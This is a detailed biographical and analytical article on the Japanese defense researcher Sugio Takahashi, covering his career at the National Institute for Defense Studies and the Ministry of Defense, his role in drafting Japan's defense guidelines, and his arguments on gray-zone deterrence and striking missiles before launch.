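# Sugio Takahashi: Career, Policy Work and Public Commentary of a Japanese Defense Researcher

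## Education and posts at the National Institute for Defense Studies

Sugio Takahashi (高橋杉雄) is a Japanese defense researcher. Since 1997 he has worked for the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the think tank of Japan's Ministry of Defense, on subjects including nuclear deterrence, military strategy and the Japan-US alliance. He has also worked in the ministry itself, where he helped draft the documents that set Japan's defense policy in 2010 and 2013. He is known among specialists for arguing that Japan should be able to attack missile forces on the ground before they fire, and to the general public for his books and broadcasts.

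Much of that work concerns the exclusively defense-oriented policy (専守防衛), under which Japan uses force only after an attack, and only to the minimum needed for self-defense. When the government consulted outside experts on a new security strategy in 2022, its position was to keep the policy, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the talks, *新たな国家安全保障戦略等の策定に関する有識者との意見交換*. The summary also included opinions at odds with the government's. The debate continued in November 2026, when Toyo Keizai Online released *【防衛・安全保障】なぜ日本に「反撃能力」が必須か*, a talk programme on the need for a "counterstrike capability" (the means to hit targets in an attacker's territory). Its headline presented the war in Ukraine as proof of the policy's "limits".

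### A research institute inside the ministry

NIDS is a research institute, a school and an archive. According to its 2026 brochure, it is Japan's only national academic institution for the study of security and has about 90 researchers and 80 administrative staff. Some of the researchers, including Takahashi, are civilians, and others are officers of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. The archive is open to the public and holds the country's largest collection of Imperial Army and Navy papers.

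NIDS also serves as a national defense university. Its main course lasts ten months and admits colonels, naval captains, mid-level ministry officials, other civil servants, company employees and foreign military officers. A second course lasts about three weeks and admits more senior people, up to major generals and heads of ministry divisions. NIDS researchers therefore work close to the people who carry out the policies they write about.

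NIDS began in 1952 as a training institute. When Takahashi arrived in 1997, it belonged to the Defense Agency, and the Ministry of Defense did not yet exist. It became an institute of the ministry in January 2007.

NIDS researchers are ministry employees but publish under their own names. NIDS's *投稿のご案内* (2026), the notice to contributors in its Japanese-language journal, states that articles give the author's personal views and do not represent those of NIDS or the ministry. In *防衛研究所元職員の「台湾有事本」が波紋* (October 2026), the magazine Sentaku reported a stir over a book on Taiwan by Takayuki Igarashi, a former NIDS employee who now teaches at Mejiro University. Igarashi holds that a war over Taiwan will not happen. The magazine suggested that the ministry might tighten its control over what people say, but no such rule has been issued.

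### Degrees

Takahashi earned a B.A. in 1995 and an M.A. in 1997, both in political science, from Waseda University in Tokyo. *TAKAHASHI Sugio*, NIDS's English profile of him, gives those dates. He received a second M.A. in political science from George Washington University in Washington, D.C., in 2006, according to *Takahashi Sugio*, an author biography on Nippon.com. By then he had been at NIDS for nine years. NIDS sends younger and mid-career researchers to universities abroad, so it may well have sent him, though this is a guess.

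Takahashi's NIDS profile omits his degree from George Washington University, probably because the page is out of date. The newest publication it lists is from 2004, two years before he graduated, and the list doesn't seem to have been updated since. NIDS does not generally leave out foreign degrees, since *Director, Department of Policy Studies*, its profile of his colleague Shigeo Kikuchi, includes an M.A. from the same university. Takahashi's degree also appears in another short biography, ISIC Japan's *Sugio Takahashi*, and there is little reason to doubt it.

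The old profile shows what Takahashi worked on at first, which the later biographies leave out. It lists four publications from 2002 to 2004. Three are about the revolution in military affairs, the idea that information technology transforms how wars are fought, and the fourth is about American missile defense.

### From assistant researcher to division head

Takahashi started at NIDS as an assistant researcher and became a senior fellow in 2009, according to Nippon.com. He was also deputy director of the Office of Strategic Planning at the Ministry of Defense from 2008 to 2016, according to ISIC Japan. In that job, he worked on the drafting team for the 2010 and 2013 National Defense Program Guidelines, the cabinet documents on Japan's defense policy and force structure, and for the guidelines on defense cooperation with the United States.

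His promotion at NIDS therefore came while he was working in the ministry. The two biographies are compatible if he kept his position at the institute throughout, and one of his papers suggests that he did. In *日本の防衛政策の現状と課題* ("The present state and problems of Japan's defense policy"), Takahashi (2014) listed only NIDS as his affiliation, six years into the ministry post. He gave no reason, but he may have preferred the affiliation under which researchers customarily express personal views.

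Such moves are not unusual at NIDS. One researcher who joined in 2003 held temporary posts in both the ministry's Defense Policy Bureau and the Cabinet Secretariat and rose to head a division at the institute, according to a career note in NIDS's commentary series *防研セミナー*.

In 2016, the year NIDS moved from Meguro to the ministry in Ichigaya, Takahashi took charge of its policy simulation office. Policy simulation is similar to wargaming. The organizers set up an imaginary crisis, and the participants debate what their own country should do and how the other countries involved would respond. The aim is to find ideas for real policy problems. According to NIDS, the office writes the scenarios, leads the discussion and produces the report afterwards. It also studies new techniques with institutes abroad.

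Translations of Takahashi's title at NIDS vary. ISIC Japan lists him as director of the Policy Simulation Office, while *Takahashi Sugio*, a biography from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists him as chief of the Policy Simulation Division. Both titles almost certainly refer to the same job. "Chief" is the safer translation because NIDS also has a more senior post, above the office, that it translates as Director (Policy Simulation).

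Takahashi left the simulation office in 2020 and later headed the Defense Policy Division. That title appears on the contributors' page (*編者紹介*) of NIDS's 2022 *East Asian Strategic Review*, for which he wrote the eighth chapter. By then Hiroyasu Akutsu was running the simulation office.

The Defense Policy Division belongs to the Policy Studies Department. NIDS's *組織* (2025), its organization chart for April 2025, lists the department's subjects as Japan's defense policy, the defense policies of other countries, strategic theory, global security and cyber security. A year later NIDS moved cyber security to a new department for advanced technologies and added defense management, the study of how to run a defense organization efficiently, to Policy Studies. Neither chart divides these subjects among the divisions, but Takahashi's division almost certainly covers defense policy, given its name.

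Nippon.com lists him one level higher, as director of the whole Policy Studies Department, which is very probably a mistake. The 2022 review lists him as head of the division, as does NIDS's *Fellows*, an undated English staff page that lists Kikuchi as department director. The staff on that page match NIDS's April 2025 list name for name. In January 2025 the department still had two people who are missing from the page, and by October it had a newcomer. For Nippon.com to be right, Takahashi would have had to become director after 2022 and return to his old job by the spring of 2025. More likely, someone shortened "head of the Defense Policy Division, Policy Studies Department" and left out the division.

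### The staff lists and a second ministry post, 2025–2026

NIDS publishes dated lists of its researchers and their fields. He appears in the Policy Studies Department, with Kikuchi as director, in the lists dated 6 January 2025, 1 April 2025, 1 October 2025 and 8 April 2026. In the Japanese lists, his fields are international security, contemporary military strategy and relations between Japan and the United States. The English lists also include nuclear deterrence and space security, neither of which was among his areas of expertise on the old profile.

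Takahashi held a post in the Ministry of Defense's Defense Policy Bureau for at least part of these months, although the lists alone suggest that he was a full-time researcher throughout. On 17 July 2026 the ministry issued a personnel order that moved him from that post, counsellor for strategic planning (戦略企画参事官), to the Minister's Secretariat, with no particular office attached. The order also gave him a concurrent appointment as an instructor at NIDS. Akito Fukui replaced him as counsellor. His surname appears in the order as 髙橋, with a variant of the usual first character, but the NIDS appointment makes it clear that this is the same man.

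He was therefore a ministry counsellor for some time before July 2026, and unless he took the post after 8 April, he held it while NIDS still counted him among its researchers. His start date is less clear. In a July 2024 order, the ministry transferred the head of NIDS's Defense Policy Division, and the counsellor for strategic planning appears to have changed posts at the same time. If Takahashi was that division head and took the vacant post, he served as counsellor for two years. However, the *Fellows* page still listed him as head of the division in spring 2025. He could have held both jobs at once, much as he seems to have remained partly at NIDS between 2008 and 2016, or NIDS could have left an old title on its website.

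The counsellor for strategic planning probably ranks at about the level of a division head in the ministry. On 1 July 2023 the ministry seems to have appointed the head of the bureau's Strategic Planning Division to the post, and it called the move a transfer (転任), although it called another official's move that day a promotion (昇任). The July 2026 order also lists Takahashi at the same civil-service grade as the outgoing head of the ministry's human resources development division. The post was a step up for Takahashi, who had last worked at the ministry as deputy director of an office.

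Takahashi's position at NIDS changed within weeks of the order. In NIDS's list of 3 August 2026, he is no longer in the Policy Studies Department. He appears near the end, alone under the heading 上席研究官 (roughly "senior research officer"). Sukeyuki Ichimasa, an arms control specialist, is listed directly below the department director, where Takahashi was in April.

It is unclear whether a 上席研究官 ranks above or below a department director such as Kikuchi. The title does not appear in the January 2025 or April 2026 lists, so NIDS may have created the post for him or revived it. The post is listed outside the research departments, after the special research officers and just before the institute's research adviser, which suggests a senior position with no division to run. Takahiro Nakamae, who works on diplomacy and the Americas, is listed directly above it under a similar title with the prefix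 特任 ("specially appointed").

NIDS may already have its own English translation of 上席研究官. Its English list doesn't settle this, because it is still dated 8 April 2026 and has Takahashi under his old department. But his title on his old English profile is "Research Director", which matches none of his earlier posts. The publications on that profile stop in 2004, but NIDS seems to update the titles on these profiles even when it leaves the rest alone. Kikuchi's profile, for example, has "Department of Policy Studies", which appears to be newer wording, since the English list still had "Policy Studies Department" in October 2025. "Research Director" could therefore be the institute's translation of 上席研究官.

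## Drafting Japan's defense guidelines, 2008–2016

The National Defense Program Guidelines (防衛計画の大綱) were Japan's main statement of defense policy from 1976 until 2022, when the National Defense Strategy replaced them. Each version assessed the threats around Japan and set out the roles of the Self-Defense Forces. A table listed the forces Japan planned to keep, which in the 2010 version included 154,000 ground personnel, about 400 tanks, 48 destroyers and 22 submarines. The government then drew up a matching five-year spending plan, the Mid-Term Defense Program.

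The cabinet and a smaller council of ministers approved the guidelines. The council was the Security Council in 2010 and the new National Security Council in 2013. The 2013 guidelines were among the new council's first substantive decisions, according to the National Institute for Defense Studies (2014).

The government adopted five versions of the defense guidelines up to 2013 and a sixth in December 2018, after Takahashi had left his ministry post. Yasuaki Chijiwa gives the dates of the first five in *未完の「脱脅威論」*, an article on the 1976 version.

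| Adopted | Prime minister | Years since previous version | Main concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1976 | Takeo Miki | – | Basic defense force |
| 28 November 1995 | Tomiichi Murayama | 19 | Basic defense force, made smaller |
| 10 December 2004 | Junichiro Koizumi | 9 | "Multifunctional, flexible, and effective" force |
| 17 December 2010 | Naoto Kan | 6 | Dynamic defense force |
| 17 December 2013 | Shinzo Abe | 3 | Dynamic joint defense force |

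In his November 2014 paper for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Takahashi attributed the shrinking intervals between versions to rapid change in East Asian security. Elections also affected the timing. The 2004 version called for a review after five years, but the Democratic Party of Japan won power in 2009 and postponed the decision by a year to re-examine the policy, according to *Japan* (2011), a chapter in NIDS's annual strategic review. The Liberal Democrats returned to power in December 2012, and the new cabinet decided to revise the guidelines again. The 2010 version was meant to last about a decade but was replaced after exactly three years.

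### Takahashi's place on the drafting team

The ISIC Japan biography is the main evidence that Takahashi helped draft the guidelines. The contributor's note to his 2018 article on gray-zone deterrence has almost the same wording. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, so Takahashi is probably the source of both, and the note adds little independent evidence.

Still, the claim is credible because he held a relevant post at the time. His byline in the May 2014 commentary *New QDR, New NDPG, and New Defense Guidelines* lists him as both a senior fellow at NIDS and deputy director of the ministry's Office of Strategic Planning, which confirms that he kept his position at the institute while he worked in the ministry.

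Drafting was collective, and neither biography credits Takahashi with a particular passage. Noboru Yamaguchi's *Deciphering the New National Defense Program Guidelines of Japan* (Tokyo Foundation, 2011) traces "dynamic deterrence," the central idea of the 2010 guidelines, to an advisory council's report of August 2009. It adds that a second council, set up after the change of government, used the term again a year later. Business executives chaired both councils, and the government and the ruling party debated the second report before the cabinet approved the guidelines. Takahashi was already at the ministry in 2009 and could have helped the first council, but there is no evidence that he did. His views on the guidelines are much clearer, because he discussed them in signed articles.

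### The dynamic defense force of 2010

The 1976 guidelines were based on the "basic defense force" concept, under which Japan would keep a balanced force able to repel a "limited and small-scale" invasion without help. An official later put the size of such an invasion at three to four divisions. The force was supposed to deter an attack by existing, and how often its ships and aircraft went out mattered less.

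The government dropped this concept in the *National Defense Program Guidelines for FY 2011 and beyond* (2010). It judged a large-scale landing unlikely and was more worried about the "gray zone", which it defined as "confrontations over territory, sovereignty and economic interests that are not to escalate into wars". In Japanese, the last phrase means roughly "short of armed conflict", which is a weaker claim about escalation.

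A "dynamic defense force" would deter by continuously watching the surrounding sea and air, training visibly and moving units quickly. The government said the force needed readiness, mobility, flexibility, sustainability and versatility. It planned to cut "Cold War-style" equipment, strengthen the submarine fleet and put small units on outlying islands that had none. Because money was short, much of the funding had to come from savings elsewhere in the forces.

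Takahashi's 2012 article *Japan's Defense Policy and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* explains why patrols might deter a challenger. Deterrence theory grew out of the effort to prevent all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and theorists had noticed that deterrence tended to fail in two cases. In a fait accompli, the challenger changes the situation before the defender has time to respond, for instance by occupying an island. In a limited probe, the challenger takes a small step to find out what the defender will tolerate. A large army kept at home does little against either, but constant surveillance and exercises might work because they leave no gap in time or place to exploit. Takahashi wanted Japan and the United States to conduct surveillance and training jointly and to share bases.

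In *「動的防衛力」構想の含意と課題* ("Implications and problems of the 'dynamic defense force' concept"), the political scientist Masahiro Matsumura objected that the government had never stated the strategy behind the concept, so it was unclear how the equipment, organization and posture of the forces as a whole should change. He blamed the way Japan writes such documents, which does not follow the American practice of working consistently from broad aims down to specific instructions. He thought the new force was mainly a reaction to Chinese activity around the southwestern islands.

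Matsumura's criticism of the strategy is stronger than his criticism of the forces. The 2010 guidelines assert that visible activity deters but barely explain how, so readers have to turn to articles like Takahashi's for the reasoning. Matsumura was too harsh about how the guidelines handle the forces. They include a table of units and equipment and are fairly clear about what to cut and where to send people, though they don't show how the planners arrived at the numbers.

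Takahashi does not appear to have answered Matsumura directly. He did discuss resources in *動的防衛力の構築へ* ("Toward building a dynamic defense force"), a chapter for a NIDS volume on "strategic management". He defined that term as building a defense force wisely and using it wisely, and argued that Japan had to do both because it could not expect a dramatic rise in its defense budget. This is a reasonable case for setting priorities, but it doesn't provide the strategy that Matsumura found missing.

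### The dynamic joint defense force of 2013

A dispute with China soon put the 2010 concept to a hard test. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, from their private owner. China then began sending government ships to the area continuously. In January 2013 a Chinese destroyer aimed its fire-control radar at a Japanese destroyer, and that November China declared an air defense identification zone that covered the islands.

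NIDS researchers reviewed the dynamic defense force while the new cabinet was preparing its revision. In *日本 検証・動的防衛力*, they argued that Japan needed to combine steady surveillance with rapid deployment and preparation for more intense fighting.

The government moved in that direction in the *National Defense Program Guidelines for FY 2014 and beyond* (2013). It warned that gray-zone situations "tend to linger" and might become more serious, planned to send units forward early in a crisis, and put more weight on control of the sea and air. It also changed how it chose priorities. Planners assessed the three services' capabilities together against a range of possible situations, which is the main sense in which the new force was "joint".

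The official list of qualities became readiness, sustainability, resiliency and connectivity. Takahashi explained in the 2014 paper that the first two had been in the guidelines since 2004 and the last two were new. Resiliency meant having enough equipment of good enough quality, and stronger foundations to support it. Connectivity meant working with other ministries, local governments, private companies and the United States. Both partly corrected the 2010 approach, which had relied on getting more activity out of limited forces.

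### What the 2013 guidelines left undone

Most of the 2014 paper is about unfinished work. It is unusually frank for someone who had helped draft the policy.

He first discussed the gray zone, which he thought had become a "darker gray" in three years. Deterrence in 2010 was designed to stop a crisis from starting. Patrols would show a neighbor that it had no opening for "opportunistic creeping expansion", his term for gradually changing the status quo at sea through accomplished facts. By 2013 the crisis had already started, so Japan had to sustain a long response and keep the confrontation from escalating. The 2013 guidelines reflected this change, but he thought the concept of deterrence still needed revision.

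He wanted Japan to improve in three ways. First, it needed to know quickly what was happening and share the information in real time, including with the United States. Second, it needed "flexible deterrent options", meaning exercises or other military moves it could carry out at short notice to signal its intentions. Third, it needed forces able to cope if escalation came anyway, which required more and better equipment and more patrols.

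Gray-zone incidents also posed a legal problem, because police agencies and the Self-Defense Forces share responsibility for them and the forces may need a special order before taking on a policing role. Takahashi called for strengthening the capabilities of both and for rules that would let the forces act promptly once they had the order.

The second task was to keep policy up to date. Equipment takes many years to develop and buy, which favors a document with a long "best-before date" (賞味期限). But in a fast-changing region, a document written to last must be too general for planners to decide from it what to buy first. Takahashi's solution was to improve the new capability assessments and change priorities whenever they showed a need. The 2013 exercise had produced nine priority areas, from surveillance and missile defense to disaster relief and peacekeeping. Nine is a lot for a list meant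 to set priorities, although he did not criticize it on those grounds.

He also cited Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Takahashi thought much of a strategy document's value came from drafting it, because the process made officials see what decisions they faced and what they had to consider. He therefore wanted them to keep reviewing the text against events after the cabinet had approved it.

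The third task was updating the alliance with the United States. The two countries had no standing body to coordinate their forces. Under their 1997 agreement, they could set up a coordination mechanism only if someone attacked Japan or a crisis nearby threatened its security. They couldn't use it after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, when American forces joined the relief effort. Takahashi compared the arrangement to a switch that had to be turned on and off, which was a poor fit for gray-zone incidents that escalate gradually. He proposed a permanent mechanism, though not a single command like that of NATO or the US-South Korea alliance. He also wanted the revised agreement to cover space, cyberspace and missile defense, where the two countries had not been cooperating in 1997.

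### The Japan-US guidelines of 2015

In *The Guidelines for Japan-U.S. Defense Cooperation* (2015), released five months later on 27 April, the two governments agreed to establish a "standing Alliance Coordination Mechanism" for use in every phase from peacetime to war. Its membership would vary with the situation and could include officials from all the relevant agencies. The governments also agreed to strengthen their joint planning in peacetime and to consider flexible deterrent options in a crisis. Each military kept its own chain of command. The agreement created no legal obligations and did not require either government to pass laws or spend money.

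All this is close to what Takahashi had asked for, but it doesn't show that he persuaded anyone. Negotiations were well advanced when his paper appeared. The Ministry of Defense's page on the revision lists a ministers' statement from October 2013 and an interim report from October 2014, a month before the paper. As a member of the drafting team, he may have been explaining a position the ministry already held.

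As early as June 2013, in *Upgrading the Japan-U.S. Defense Guidelines*, Takahashi pointed out that the alliance had no permanent institution for combined operations and that Japanese and U.S. forces would have to operate separately in a war. The guidelines were in effect a substitute for a joint command, since they contained the procedures for coordination.

Mike Mochizuki, writing for the Japan Economic Foundation, accepted that the new institutions were important but noted that they did not define the policies or strategies the allies should pursue. Matsumura had made a similar point about the 2010 guidelines. Less than a month after the agreement's release, Takahashi published *Rebuilding Deterrence* (2015), on the problems the alliance still faced.

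### Later writing on the gray zone

After he left the ministry, Takahashi conceded in *Security Environment surrounding Japan*, a chapter from about 2018, that the 2010 concept of dynamic deterrence "did not effectively work" against China's challenge after September 2012. He added that Japan had shown no "physical window of opportunity" at the time. If so, the failure is worse for the theory than a lapse in patrols would have been, because the ships came even though Japan had left no gap.

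In the chapter, Takahashi also used the economist Thomas Schelling's account of "salami tactics" to explain why it matters to act early. A challenger using these tactics takes one slice at a time, each too small to justify a war. Deterrence can protect the next slice, but to recover one already taken, the defender must force the challenger to give it back, a harder task that strategists call compellence.

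His 2018 article proposed three principles for deterrence in the gray zone. The defender should combine denial (making the challenger's move fail) with punishment (harming the challenger in response), use the whole government as well as the military, and keep open "the window to escalation", presumably so that the challenger can't count on the dispute staying small. The last principle is in some tension with the 2014 paper, where he wanted to keep escalation under control, because a defender would have to make escalation believable and still avoid it.

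China's missiles made this harder. In the chapter, Takahashi described a dilemma for American forces in the region. Spreading them out limits how many a single missile strike can destroy, but a thin, scattered presence may look like an opening for another small advance. To deter that, the United States would want substantial forces close by.

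## The case for striking missiles before launch, 2005–2022

Missiles threatened both Japan and the American forces based there. On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a Taepodong missile over the country, and in December 2003 the government decided to buy ballistic missile defense, which uses sensors and interceptors to destroy missiles after launch. Ships with the Aegis combat system fire at missiles high in their flight, and PAC-3 batteries on land fire at any that get through. But Japan had no means of hitting the launchers and relied on the United States to do so, as it still did under the 2015 Japan-U.S. Defense Guidelines.

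The gap was a matter of policy, since the government had long held that such strikes could be lawful. In a statement of 29 February 1956 on behalf of Prime Minister Ichiro Hatoyama, it said the constitution could not require Japan to sit and wait for destruction. Under the statement, hitting an attacker's missile bases would legally count as self-defense if Japan was attacked with missiles, had no other means of defense, and did no more than necessary. Later governments kept this view but chose not to acquire the weapons. The strike debate "has been percolating for decades", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Five Things to Know About Japan’s Possible Acquisition of Strike Capability* (2017).

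### The 2005 article

Others raised the idea before Takahashi. In March 2003 the head of the Defense Agency, Shigeru Ishiba, told parliament that a strike capability was worth studying, according to Isao Miyaoka's 2024 history of the policy, *日本の反撃能力保有に至る政治過程に関する考察*. The 2004 edition of NIDS's annual strategic review listed attacks on launch bases as a fourth response to missiles, after diplomacy, American retaliation and missile defense.

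Takahashi first wrote at length about striking missiles before launch in October 2005, in the NIDS journal article *専守防衛下の敵地攻撃能力をめぐって* ("On the capability to attack enemy territory under the exclusively defense-oriented policy"). *Dealing with the ballistic missile threat* (Takahashi 2006) returned to the subject, and its English title closely matches the Japanese one. According to Daisuke Inoue's summary in *日本の「反撃能力」の運用構想の一案*, a Ground Self-Defense Force paper on how Japan might carry out such strikes, the 2005 article concluded that Japan should acquire a strike capability within the alliance, as one part of its missile defense system. Inoue thinks this conclusion broadly matches current policy but finds little in the article about how to run an operation.

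The article gives figures from the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers but destroyed almost none. Iraq fired 88 Scuds, 35 of them in the seven days before the hunt began. The rate then fell from five a day to about one and a half a day for the rest of the war. Inoue credits the air attacks with some of the drop. That may well be right, although Iraq could also have been saving its missiles or running short.

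### Fifty missiles at once

The question became urgent in June 2020, when the government halted its plan for Aegis Ashore, a land-based interceptor system. In August the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for the ability to stop missiles inside an opponent's territory. Shinzo Abe, about to step down as prime minister, promised on 11 September that the government would set out a policy by the end of the year.

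Takahashi published NIDS Commentary No. 140, *「ミサイル阻止に関する安全保障政策」をめぐる論点整理*, on 29 October. He used the term "missile interdiction capability" (ミサイル阻止力) for the means to destroy missiles on the ground before launch. He judged it by whether it would add anything to Japan's existing missile defense.

He began with the weaknesses of relying on interceptors or strike weapons alone. If the defender has only interceptors, the attacker can choose when and where to fire. It can move many launchers into place undisturbed and carry out a saturation attack, firing more missiles at once than the interceptors can handle. A defender with only strike weapons has to find and destroy truck-mounted launchers, which the Gulf War had shown to be extremely hard.

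A defender with both can make a saturation attack much harder to organize, because launch crews have to prepare while avoiding attack. Japan could harass the trucks, hit the command system that coordinates them, or destroy the roads and bridges these heavy vehicles need. Takahashi called the result the "suppression effect" (制圧効果), in which strikes disrupt the whole launch operation even if they destroy few launchers.

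He gave the example of a salvo of 50 missiles that suppression might break into five waves of ten, a minute apart. He stressed that the numbers were imaginary. A defense that can engage 20 missiles at a time could not fire at 30 of them if all 50 arrived together, but it could engage every missile in waves of ten. He therefore described strikes as "pre-boost phase" missile defense, an extra layer that works before the missile's engine ignites.

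The reasoning is sound if the defense is ready again within a minute and has enough interceptors for all 50 missiles. Spreading out the arrivals does not help a defender that is running out of interceptors, unless the strikes also prevent some launches.

Takahashi also used suppression to answer the standard objection that mobile launchers are hard to hit. SpaceWar had reported that objection in July 2006, quoting a writer named Katsumata, who warned that Tomahawk cruise missiles had worked poorly against Scuds because Scuds move. Katsumata also warned that Japanese aircraft could not suppress enemy air defenses, and a senior air force official told him a sortie would be like a suicide attack. Takahashi's argument lowers the standard that strikes have to meet, because they can target bridges and command posts, which do not move.

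It doesn't remove the difficulty, though. He wanted the attacks to continue without pause, which takes a great many weapons. Japan has since planned to buy 400 Tomahawks. They fly below the speed of sound, and Inoue points out that a launcher may have left by the time one arrives. He also cites an American wargame in which China shot down about a quarter of the cruise missiles fired at its mainland.

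### Adding to American strikes

Some critics asked why Japan needed such weapons when the United States already had them. Takahashi replied that no amount of striking power is enough in this kind of operation. If American forces contribute 100 units and Japan adds 20, Japan's share may further restrict the launchers or even stop a nuclear missile. He didn't regard this as a real change in the old division of labor, in which Japan was the "shield" and the United States the "spear".

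He noted that Japan had spent more than 100 billion yen a year on missile defense, or over 2 trillion yen in total. Missile defense would remain the core of the system, he said, even if Japan now spent the same amount each year on strikes.

This argument is the weakest part of Takahashi's commentary. The Japan Times (2021) and the Heritage Foundation (2021) both listed the budget among the obstacles to a strike capability, and past spending on interceptors doesn't make new missiles affordable. His argument that more is always better could justify almost any purchase, and he didn't compare the extra 20 units with the interceptors the same money would buy.

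Takahashi had a stronger case when he refused to treat strikes as a replacement for missile defense. The Diplomat (2020) had published a warning that adopting strikes as the only alternative to Aegis Ashore would be "a short-circuit response". Takahashi agreed that the question was how to combine strikes with missile defense.

### Preemption, escalation and the constitution

Takahashi thought missile interdiction should not be confused with preemption, which means attacking before the other side does. He argued that a country with missile defense does not need to preempt because it can meet the first attack with interceptors. It would strike only if the attacks continued, to weaken the later ones.

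Takahashi's rule draws a clear distinction, but Japan would have to face the opening salvo with interceptors alone, and suppression would help only afterwards. That salvo is the most likely to be a well-timed saturation attack, because the attacker can prepare it undisturbed.

Takahashi's rule also avoided a later dispute within the governing coalition over when Japan could strike. The Liberal Democrats held that Japan could strike once it determined that an enemy had begun a planned attack, even if no missile had landed. Their partner Komeito wanted to wait until the enemy had struck, according to the Stimson Center's 2022 article *Why Japan's Missile Defense Requires Counterstrike Capabilities*. Takahashi's position on timing was closer to Komeito's.

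Some opponents rejected the distinction. The journalist Tetsuo Maeda (2021), writing in a trade union magazine, equated base strikes with preemption and called the campaign for them constitutional revision in another form. In the same issue, the legal scholar Masahiko Shimizu (2021) argued that such strikes conflict with Article 9, which renounces war and bars Japan from keeping armed forces.

Takahashi treated the legality of strikes as settled by the 1956 statement and focused on which weapons Japan could own. The government bans weapons useful only for devastating another country, and cites intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers as examples. He pointed out that this rule dates from the Cold War, when people assumed such missiles carried nuclear warheads. Precision weapons can now hit military targets and limit the damage around them. Strategists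 call such attacks "counterforce", as opposed to "countervalue" attacks on cities and the economy. He therefore considered weapons accurate enough to hit only launchers, missile stores and command posts compatible with the constitution and the exclusively defense-oriented policy.

The argument about weapons is persuasive if one accepts the government's reading of Article 9, which Shimizu does not. But the 1956 statement also requires that Japan have no other means of defense. Takahashi did not explain how Japan could meet that condition when American forces were available to strike. Inoue suggests that Japan might meet it if interceptors have failed, have run out or face simultaneous attacks from several places.

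Escalation gets little attention in the commentary. Inoue cites the military journalist Shunji Taoka, who doubts that the threat of a counterstrike deters anyone who isn't already cautious, and who expects an enemy at war to hit back again. This criticism applies less to suppression, which disrupts launches whether or not the enemy is afraid. However, a nuclear-armed state that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them sooner. Takahashi mentioned nuclear missiles only as something the extra strikes might stop.

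### Would neighbors respond with an arms race?

Takahashi took this objection seriously but gave three reasons why he thought the risk was extremely small. The first was that missiles had already spread. He estimated that China had 2,000 missiles and North Korea several hundred. South Korea and Taiwan had them too, and Japan was the only one of the five with no ground-launched ballistic or cruise missiles of this kind in service.

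His second reason was that Japan's share of the combined defense spending of Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan had fallen from 37.9% in 1998 to 16.7% in 2019. He left out North Korea for lack of data.

The third was statistical. He compared annual defense spending from 1998 to 2019 using correlation coefficients, which run from -1 to 1 and measure how closely two series move together. With 22 years of data, he counted anything above 0.42 as statistically significant. The coefficient for Japan and China was only 0.33, and he concluded that China had not taken Japan's spending into account at all. Spending followed domestic GDP much more closely in Japan (0.98), South Korea (0.99), China (0.87) and the United States (0.81), but not in Taiwan (-0.08). He thought this showed that a Japanese strike capability would not set off an arms race.

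Takahashi's correlations are weak evidence of causation, because two series that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, and the usual significance test doesn't allow for this. In his results, China's spending correlated slightly better with South Korea's (0.89) than with China's own GDP (0.87), yet hardly anyone would conclude that China sets its budget in response to South Korea's. Takahashi attributed the South Korean correlation to some other factor, probably economic growth, but the GDP correlations have the same weakness. Comparing year-to-year changes would have been a better test.

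A low correlation doesn't prove that Japan's neighbors were indifferent either. Japan had no strike capability in those years, so the data contain no case of a neighbor reacting to one. China could also respond without raising its total budget, for example by building more launchers and fewer ships.

The count of existing missiles is better evidence. A country that already has 2,000 missiles has less reason to change its plans because Japan acquires a few hundred. The library of the Parliament of Australia described Japan's 2022 decisions as coming "amid a mounting arms race, including missile proliferation". That fits Takahashi's view that the competition was already under way, but doesn't show whether Japan has since made it worse.

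### The counterstrike capability of December 2022

On 16 December 2022 the cabinet approved a National Security Strategy, a National Defense Strategy and a Defense Buildup Program, which together committed Japan to a "counterstrike capability" (反撃能力). The government's case for it resembles Takahashi's in most respects.

| | Takahashi, October 2020 | Government, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Why missile defense is not enough | Saturation attacks can overwhelm it | Saturation attacks and hypersonic weapons make a full defense increasingly difficult |
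| When Japan may strike | After a first attack, if attacks continue | After an armed attack that uses missiles, if force is unavoidable |
| Targets | Launchers, missile stores, command posts | Targets in the opponent's territory, with no mention of command posts |
| Weapons | Precise ones, types left open | Long-range "stand-off" missiles fired from beyond the enemy's reach |
| American role | Main striking force | Basic division of roles unchanged |
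| Main purpose | Helping interceptors succeed | Deterring an invasion |
| Exclusively defense-oriented policy | Compatible | Compatible |

The Liberal Democrats had included command posts in their April 2022 proposal but, according to Miyaoka, left them out to satisfy Komeito.

The Government of Japan's *National Defense Strategy* (2022) reaffirmed the exclusively defense-oriented policy. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Significance and Challenges of Possessing the Counterstrike Capability* objected that people had until then understood such a capability to go beyond that policy. Takahashi had at least given the accuracy of modern weapons as a reason for the change.

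Takahashi's argument and the government's policy differ most in purpose. Takahashi wrote about limiting the damage once a war had begun and said almost nothing about deterrence, while the government called counterstrike a key to deterring an invasion. The two purposes are compatible if an enemy gives up because it expects its attack to fail. Shinya Oguma (2025) interprets the strategy this way in a NIDS paper on the 2022 changes.

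*持続的拒否と戦略縦深の新防衛戦略* (2026), by Kuniharu Kakihara and colleagues, drew on eight anonymous interviews with people who had helped make the policy. These former officials also feared that China's growing nuclear forces might make the United States hesitate in a regional war. They wanted Japan to build its own missiles because these would complicate an enemy's calculations even if the United States hesitated. Like Takahashi, they cited the declining value of missile defense, but his 100-plus-20 example assumes that the Americans are already striking.

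The similarities don't show that he influenced the decision. Abe's successor, Yoshihide Suga, was unenthusiastic about a strike capability, and on 18 December 2020, seven weeks after the commentary, the cabinet approved two new Aegis ships and a longer-range anti-ship missile but did not adopt one. Miyaoka attributes the eventual change to the worsening security situation, American strategy and public opinion. In Nikkei polls, more people opposed a strike capability than supported it in July 2020, but by November 2022, 65% supported it.

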